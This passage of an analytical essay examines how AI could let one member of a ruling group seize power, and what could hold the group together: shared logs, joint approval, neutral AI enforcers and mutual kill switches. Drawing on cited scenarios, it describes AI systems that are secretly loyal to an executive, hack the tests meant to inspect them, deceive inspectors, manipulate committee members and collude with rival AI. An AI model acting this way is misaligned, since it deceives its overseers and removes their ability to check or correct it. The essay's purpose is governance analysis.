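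Papazyan illustrates the results with three rivals. If they start close together, they build up power at similar rates and remain equal. If two start close together and well ahead of the third, those two keep pace with each other while the third lets his power decay to nothing, leaving a two-person oligarchy. If one starts far ahead, the other two give up and he becomes a dictator. His lead also lets him relax. With the example's numbers, he settles at about 40% of the greatest power he could have, and a powerless rival who tried to catch up would gain less than half of what he would need to make his first efforts worthwhile.

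One member could become dominant without expelling the others. The police chief might look at the general's AI budget, conclude that he can never match it, and stop asking for money to try. Because no single decision would look like a defection, colleagues watching for a coup might not notice the shift in power.

In the model, a large enough shock can move a group from a path toward equality onto one toward oligarchy or dictatorship. A sudden AI advance that reached one ruler's laboratory before the others' might have this effect. If AI reduces the role of luck in conflicts (a higher λ), rivals who are already nearly equal have a stronger reason to match one another, but a rival who is clearly ahead pulls away faster. Papazyan's main finding is that equality always breaks down in a large enough society, because each person faces too many rivals for extra power to be worth acquiring. But with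 the figures from his illustration, equality can survive among as many as 26 rivals. Most ruling councils are smaller than that, so the starting gap in power would matter more for them than the number of seats.

These results depend heavily on how far ahead the rivals look. Papazyan finds that if they are patient enough, they all keep building until they reach the maximum, and equality becomes the only stable outcome. The model also contains no alliances, which he leaves for later work. Two rivals who are each weaker than the leader therefore cannot pool their strength the way the administrator, the police chief and the general did to stop the minister. For a small group whose members know one another, this omission probably leads the model to overstate the likelihood of dictatorship.

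### Whether wealth would remove the motive

AI might make a country so rich that no ruler would bother to rob his colleagues. If a third of the income already buys everything a ruler could want, he seems to have little reason to risk his life for the rest.

Making a country richer reduces a member's gain from removing the others only if each doubling of his own wealth adds less to his satisfaction than the one before. Economists often assume that each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from a third of the income to all of it is about 1.6 doublings, whether the country is poor or unimaginably rich, so on this assumption the gain does not shrink at all. It seems plausible that further doublings would matter less for buying houses and yachts, but less so for armies, monuments or projects in space.

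Wealth raises what a plotter stands to lose. Suppose a third of the income puts a ruler 5 doublings above what he would have after a failed takeover. He should attempt a takeover only if his chance of success is above 76%. If AI makes the country about 30,000 times richer, his share puts him 20 doublings above that level, and he needs a chance above 93%. Wealth would therefore discourage risky takeovers much more than near-certain ones. If AI also made a takeover nearly certain to succeed, the two effects might roughly cancel out.

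Great wealth would also make it cheap to buy colleagues out. The general could offer the administrator a palace and a pension for life, and the administrator might fight less hard to keep his seat if he believed the offer. But he couldn't enforce it once he had left, so he would be relying on the general's goodwill. He might reasonably accept that risk if the general had no reason to harm him, but perhaps not if the general still saw him as a possible rival.

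Other motives do not depend on wealth. Only one person can be the most powerful in the country, however rich it is. Two rulers who disagree about religion, the succession or a war cannot settle the matter with more money. Wealth also leaves fear largely unchanged, because the ruler in the last column of the table above still attacks when he is suspicious enough, even though he gains nothing from ruling alone. If anything, a comfortable life gives him more to lose by letting another ruler attack first.

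In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain that dictators protect themselves from threats such as palace coups by putting political loyalists in jobs that require competence, even though this makes government worse. A ruler with loyal and capable AI would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence when filling posts. But he would still share the council with colleagues who had AI of their own, and removing them would end the remaining danger from the people around him.

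None of this shows that a ruler who could remove his colleagues would do it. Sulla could perhaps have taken supreme power in 88 BC, but he went back to being consul. Some people like having colleagues, believe in sharing power, or want the approval of people who would condemn a takeover. But the fourth premise does not require most rulers to be ambitious. In a group of ten, if each member had an independent 10% chance of being willing to take over, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 65%. A takeover would then depend on whether a willing member also had the opportunity. People who reach the top of an authoritarian regime have usually competed hard for power, so they may be more willing than average.

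### Whether the first mover wins in the end

Even if a group divides its AI equally and nobody attacks at first, the balance may not last. Past balances of power rested on weapons that changed slowly. Advanced AI could design new weapons and better AI, so a member who was safe last year might be defenseless after one discovery in a colleague's laboratory. Because every member would know this, the safest course for the first to gain a decisive lead might be to sabotage everyone else's AI before it caught up. On this argument, a member who held back would only leave the opportunity to someone less restrained, and a group of rulers with separate AI systems is likely to end up as one ruler.

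How likely one member is to remove the others depends on whether the danger declines over time. Suppose three new generations of AI arrive each year, and each has a 10% chance of giving some member a lead that he uses to remove the others. After five years, only about one group in five would still be collegial, and in the long run almost none would. But if the chance halved with each generation, because the rulers learned to guard against surprises or because further advances mattered less, about 81% of groups would never fall to one member. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth, but the argument that a single ruler will emerge requires the danger to last beyond the first few years.

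A member with a decisive lead also might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This shows that people can recognize that a monopoly is about to end and still let it end. But the United States had few bombs at first, and a war would have been enormously destructive, so the case does not show what a leader would do if victory were easy. Later, the threat of retaliation made a nuclear first strike pointless. Rulers with AI might deter one another in the same way for a time, but only if each could be sure that his means of retaliation would survive the next discovery.

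The argument also assumes that the rulers have separate AI systems and compete to improve them. If they shared one system, no member could get ahead by improving his own, and all of them would benefit from each advance. They would have little to gain from a struggle if the shared system refused to help any of them against the others. But they would depend entirely on that refusal, because none of them would have another system to fall back on.

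## How AI could be used to keep a ruling group together

The argument's fifth premise is that nothing except mutual dependence would hold a ruling group together. This would be false if the group shared an AI system that reliably refused to take sides. Past oligarchs often learned of a colleague's plans too late, and any force they hired or shared could end up following one of them, as Rome's legions followed Sulla. AI might let a ruling group monitor its members reliably and give it an enforcer that none of them owns.

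Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine such an arrangement in *AI 2027*, in the ending where executives and officials think about seizing power but hold back. The specification of their AI is vague about whose orders come first, though it seems to favor the company's leadership. They form an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, and adopt four rules:

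- Every member, along with his staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all use of the AI except by consumers.
- The full committee must approve any change to the specification.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank orders from any individual leader.
- The AI should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AI systems.

### Letting every member read the logs

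If members of the ruling group share their AI logs and the general asks the AI which officers would help him arrest the police chief, the police chief can read the question the same day. The general has to plan without AI or reveal his plan. In the earlier example of a suspicious police appointment, doubt about the leader's aim made an ally slower to revolt. Shared logs could remove much of that doubt.

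The logs also affect an upcoming election in the story. By March 2028, the AI could be the world's best campaign adviser, and the committee's members support different candidates. Because of the logs, none of them can secretly ask it for help, so they have to argue about what help to allow. They agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise tell the public.

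Seeing what a colleague is doing makes an existing threat easier to use, but it doesn't restore dependence by need or by threat. As with the councils in Boix and Svolik's model, information is of little use to members who could not remove a leader they knew had cheated. The police chief needs a way to act on what he reads, such as his own officers or a veto over the AI.

The logs would also have to cover every copy of every capable model, and start before anyone had a reason to avoid them. In the AI Futures Project's story about a chief executive who takes over the world, the executive plans with an internal model that never refuses a request and keeps no record of the conversation. He then tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating insider threats, and they give him the access he needs to disable other monitoring. The government later creates an oversight committee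 and takes away his special access, but by then the company's AI is secretly loyal to him.

Nobody could read all of these logs unaided. *AI 2027* describes 400,000 copies of the leading model running in February 2028, each thinking at 75 times human speed, which is roughly equivalent to 30 million people thinking without a break. If 20 committee members each had a staff of 100, every staff member would have to keep up with the equivalent of 15,000 people. AI assistants would therefore do the reading, and members would learn of a plot only if the assistants reported it. If the assistants were copies of the model they were checking, both could have the same hidden loyalty.

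A weaker model might be a safer reader because it would be less likely to share the loyalty. Earlier in the story, researchers catch many of a stronger model's lies by using weaker models to read the messages its copies send one another. This works partly because the researchers have cut off the copies' private channel and made them write in English.

Openness has a drawback for the members too. Those who learn of the general's plot from a shared log may also learn how the police chief intends to defend his ministry. Members could keep defensive plans out of the shared logs, but then a plotter would hide his plan by calling it defensive.

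### Requiring joint approval

A rule of joint approval makes the members of a ruling group need each other again, because none of them can act without the others' consent. Pinochet needed the signatures of Merino and Mendoza to expel Leigh from Chile's junta. Even if AI can replace a member's clerks and soldiers, the others still need his signature as long as the AI systems check for it.

Such a rule could be much stronger than the rules of Stalin's Politburo. Those rules depended on officials who would refuse an improper order, and by the late 1930s there were no such officials left for Stalin to fear. If developers train the committee's rule into the systems that run the army and the ministries, the systems will refuse an order that lacks approval, so the members would not need loyal soldiers of their own to enforce it.

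This protection lasts only until somebody replaces the model. If the president sends soldiers to the data center and finds engineers willing to retrain the AI, he can remove the rule. The other members then need a force that can stop or at least delay him. Guards from several ministries would help, as would chips designed to run only approved models. But while most soldiers are still human, the rule depends on them as much as on the AI.

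It also matters which decisions the rule covers. In *AI 2027*, the committee controls the AI's specification, but the president, after consulting the committee and his advisers, makes the most important decision of the year, which is to try to defeat China instead of making a deal. The members' veto protects them from an AI loyal only to him, but it does not give them an equal say in policy. Similarly, members of the Chilean junta could veto laws, but this gave them no control over the secret police.

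Requiring unanimity also slows decisions. If each member of a 15-person committee has an independent 95% chance of approving a useful change, all 15 will approve it only about 46% of the time. If a foreign power is attacking the country's networks, members will want a quicker procedure, and one of them may offer to take charge until the danger passes.

A member who holds emergency powers for 48 hours has enough time to arrest a committee. The members could instead allow emergency orders against foreign attackers but never against one another, and never let those orders change the AI systems' specification. Even then, an order to move armed robots into the capital might be meant for defense or for a coup. The systems would have to determine which, or wait for a vote while the attack continued. A group that often faces real emergencies may also come to treat exceptions as normal, which would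 help a patient plotter.

Members may also approve things they don't understand. By April 2028 in the story, the AI is far more capable than any person, and AI systems have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. The human researchers cannot keep up, so an official voting on a change to the specification would understand even less than they do.

Suppose a proposed change contains a clause that subtly favors one member, and each of the 15 members has a 20% chance of noticing it. If they check independently, the chance that nobody notices is about 3.5%. If they all rely on one AI's explanation, which has a 20% chance of mentioning the problem, the clause gets through 80% of the time, so requiring 15 signatures protects members little more than requiring one. Members would be safer using AI advisers from different developers, but these may no longer exist if the government has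 merged its AI companies into one project.

### AI that refuses to take sides

If the rulers shared an AI army that would not arrest, disarm or spy on a member without a valid vote of the group, this would restore a form of dependence based on threat. No member would personally command the army, but anyone plotting against the others would have to fear it. Rome's leading men once had similar protection when they could rely on the legions to obey the state.

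If every member knew that the AI would help nobody against the others, none would gain from a power struggle. Ambitious members would lose their motive to attack, and frightened members would have less reason to fear an attack. In the earlier example of two rulers who feared each other, a first strike succeeded 70% of the time, and even moderate suspicion led to an attack. If the shared AI cut that chance below about 45%, a ruler would do better to wait even if he were certain that his colleague was about to attack. The AI therefore wouldn't have to be perfectly impartial to prevent attacks driven by mutual fear.

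An AI system could apply the same rule for as long as its owners kept it running, whereas the party elders who once checked China's leaders grew old or retired.

Rulers who already have separate fleets could move to a shared system gradually. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a version of this in which the United States and China jointly design a new AI to enforce a treaty, then replace their old systems with it. For example, two rulers with 100 machines each could replace them at the same pace with machines that defend whichever side is attacked.

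| Share of each fleet replaced | Machines an attacker can use | Machines that oppose him |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 60% | 40 | 160 |
| All | 0 | 200 |

In this illustration, a ruler can start first without becoming easier to defeat. If he has replaced 30 of his 100 machines with ones that only defend, and his rival has replaced none, he can attack with only 70, but all 100 will still defend him. Machines that only defend would solve the problem in Chad, where the troops that protected the defense minister could also overthrow the government. This works only if the new machines do what both rulers believe they will do.

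In the closest legal proposal, *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want governments to use AI agents that are loyal to the people they serve but refuse to break the law for them. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Such an agent would carry out a would-be dictator's orders where human soldiers and officials might refuse.

Punishment after the fact is a poor deterrent for an AI, which has no career or freedom to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny an inmate medicine, and the inmate loses part of his sight. Under American law, the inmate can sue a human warden, but he might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI. An AI henchman would obey the law mainly to keep its employer out of legal trouble, so it would have little reason to obey if its employer were a ruler who controls the courts.

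O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, because current models can read laws and reason about them with some reliability. Getting a model to treat the law as binding is harder. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a warning that an AI told to maximize profit legally would find loopholes, some beyond human understanding. It adds that AI agents repeatedly find shortcuts that satisfy a test without meeting its purpose. Similarly, an AI told to help the general in every way the group's charter allows might leave the police chief in office but legally cancel his electricity contract.

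Research on the idea is new. In August 2025, more than forty scholars from law, computer science and other fields met to discuss it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize their ideas and are not meant as a statement of consensus.

A lawful order can also undo the arrangement. If the specification tells the AI to obey the company's chief executive, he can order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so a law-following AI might comply. Their committee's fourth rule prevents this, but a ruling group would need to think of such rules before a member exploited their absence.

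They also suggest that military AI could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to the human military. This would work less well for a ruling group that has automated its army, because a plotter with a few loyal guards can win if most of the machines stand still. The group's charter would need a default that protects the existing members until they vote otherwise, and the AI would need a way to confirm the vote if some of them were missing or under arrest.

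All of this depends on members being able to check whom the AI serves. In the AI Futures Project's story, the heads of rival AI companies suspect the chief executive and insist that their own AI systems inspect his. His model recognizes the tests and hacks the equipment that runs them so that it passes. The government and the oversight committee dismiss the rivals' remaining doubts as envy. A few committee members consider grabbing more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. To an outsider, AI would seem to be keeping the peace within the group.

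The treaty in *AI 2027* goes wrong in a similar way. American diplomats warn that China's AI is probably disloyal, but the Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to hand over its weights. They run tests designed by the American AI, and their model passes, but the Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests. The Chinese AI is in fact disloyal, and the treaty covers up a private bargain in which the two AI systems divide the future. A ruler could likewise accept a neutral enforcer on the advice of an AI that had already betrayed him.

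In both stories, AI systems can deceive their inspectors, which may be too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project itself thinks that a government that is concerned enough should be able to stop insiders from making AI loyal to them, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing its own harmful goals. It suggests that no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system. But members who want independent inspectors need independently developed AI, and the case for a shared system was that it would end the competition to develop AI separately. So a group may have to keep some of that competition to know whether its shared AI is honest.

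### Holding one another's AI hostage

Rulers who distrust a shared enforcer could keep their own AI systems and give the others the means to destroy them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed this for countries in AI 2040: Plan A, calling it "mutually assured compute destruction." The plan recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until about 2040.

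Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes Plan A, a deal in which the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach. The American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centers would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either side broke the deal, the other could withhold the messages and destroy the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, but Plan A would have the states make themselves vulnerable on purpose.

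When each member of a ruling group can shut down the others' AI, their dependence on each other is almost purely dependence by threat. Suppose the administrator, the police chief and the general, with their earlier powers of 3, 4 and 5, have each added 8 units of AI. If the general attacks and everyone shuts down everyone else's AI, their powers return to 3, 4 and 5. The general cannot win, because he has 5 against his colleagues' combined 7.

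But suppose the police chief and the administrator had let AI replace most of their people, so that without it they would have a power of 1 each, while the general kept his soldiers. After a shutdown, he would have 5 against their combined 2, so he would have a reason to start the destruction himself. The arrangement protects members only if they would be about equally weak, or safely balanced, without AI.

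Unlike states, members of one government can arrest each other, which could make the "continue" messages work better. If the general arrests the police chief, the messages stop, and so do the general's machines. But the general might force the police chief to keep sending them, or steal his key. A deputy in a secret location could hold a second key, but the police chief would then have to trust the deputy. The interval between messages also matters, because a daily message might give the general almost a day to finish a coup, while with one every minute, a broken cable could shut down the army.

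Most ruling groups also have more than two members, and Forethought raises the difficulty this creates in an example about Europe. If Europe developed advanced AI and put some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not stop Europe without China's help. In a group of three rulers, if either of the general's colleagues can shut down his AI alone, each can blackmail him, but if both have to agree, he needs only one ally to prevent a shutdown.

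The police chief may be readier to become that ally. In the coalition model, he refused to help expel the administrator because the general would have expelled him next. If he can switch off the general's machines, he can safely join the general, and the administrator loses his seat. Mutual vulnerability could therefore keep the general and the police chief together while making the administrator less safe.

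The threat also has to work quickly. Plan A pauses software improvements from about 2030, while the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI research, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought worries that inspectors who needed several days to find a violation would be too late. Rulers watching for a coup would not have much more time than those inspectors.

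Forethought's greatest concern is that nobody would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence could here keep them from punishing a violation. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers, but it would expect to lose its own. To keep the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and both countries would lose most of their physical economy.

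The remaining chips could make retaliation even less attractive. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. If the two countries destroyed all computing power except the chips in protected storage, the United States would have ten times as much as China instead of about twice as much.

A police chief could face the same choice. Suppose his place is worth 10 while all three rule, 7 if the general has quietly pushed the administrator aside, and 4 if they have all shut down one another's AI. Once the administrator is gone, the police chief does better to accept the loss than to set off a shutdown. The general can foresee this, so the threat of a shutdown does not deter him.

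Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI destroy the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat believable, but it brings back the need for an enforcer that everyone trusts, and a mistake would be very damaging. If such a system checked once a day and had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 31%.

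Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects more broadly that monitoring can reveal violations but gives a country no reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Inspections also require trust in the equipment, the inspectors and each side's first declaration of how many chips it has. He thinks exposed data centers could lead their owner to attack first, for fear of losing them by waiting. He reports that the project's own analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

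Friedman's objection applies to the other arrangements too. A general who joined the committee when he was weak may want to leave it when he is strong, and his colleagues will only learn from perfect logs that he is leaving. Monitoring can still change incentives if it gives the others time to act while he is weak enough to stop. If the colleagues of the minister whose power rose from 10 to 13 had known, they could have stopped him before he reached 12, but monitoring would not have helped if a single discovery had caused the whole rise overnight.

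Friedman recommends that countries begin with narrow duties, reversible concessions, outside help with disputes, and notice periods for withdrawal. Rulers could start the same way, perhaps by sharing the surveillance system's logs before pooling any weapons. They would also need a way to settle disagreements without destroying anything. Outside help would be hard to find, because any judge strong enough to decide between them would be another ruler.

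### What a stable committee would mean for everyone else

Even if these arrangements protected the rulers from one another, they would not protect the public from the rulers. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee briefly discusses whether its members need safeguards against becoming too power-hungry, and whose interests the AI should serve. The members mostly avoid these questions because they have more urgent business. They later release a version of the AI to the public with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

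From 2029 in the story, poverty disappears but inequality soars, and even the wealthiest tycoon ranks below the few people who control the AI. The AI also helps the government calm dissent. The AI Futures Project calls the extreme concentration of power in the committee "less-than-desirable", and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they do not recommend the ending as a plan.

Quarrels among rulers can help the people they rule. A cheated Greek oligarch could appeal to the common people, and General Matthei made Pinochet's defeat public. If every member could read the others' plans, and the AI enforced the group's decisions, a member who wanted to side with the public would find it harder to prepare. The system that stops a member from ruling alone might also stop him from sharing power with people outside the group.

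An AI loyal to the group could make the arrangement very hard to change. The enforcer in *AI 2027*'s treaty keeps to the terms despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. Members of a ruling group might like such a guarantee, but their successors and everyone outside the group would live under rules that a few people wrote, perhaps in a hurry, to settle their own fears.

The public might still prefer a committee to a dictator. A committee is less likely to impose one person's peculiar wishes, and in the story, disagreements among its members help keep the election fair. The members also fear how Congress, the courts and the public would react if they controlled the result. The rulers of an autocracy would have less to fear, and so would any ruling group once AI had replaced the people who could expose or resist it.

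Law-following and group-loyal AI could therefore affect members of the ruling group similarly but people outside it very differently. The agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would refuse an illegal order against either a minister or an ordinary prisoner. An AI loyal only to the group would protect the minister but might carry out any order the committee had approved against the prisoner.

Rulers have an obvious reason to choose the second kind. They could borrow from Plan A just as selectively. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum post about the plan, lists four principles, one of which includes kill switches controlled by the rival. Two others, publishing AI research and letting companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, would spread power more widely. A ruling group could install the switches among its members and leave out the other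 principles.
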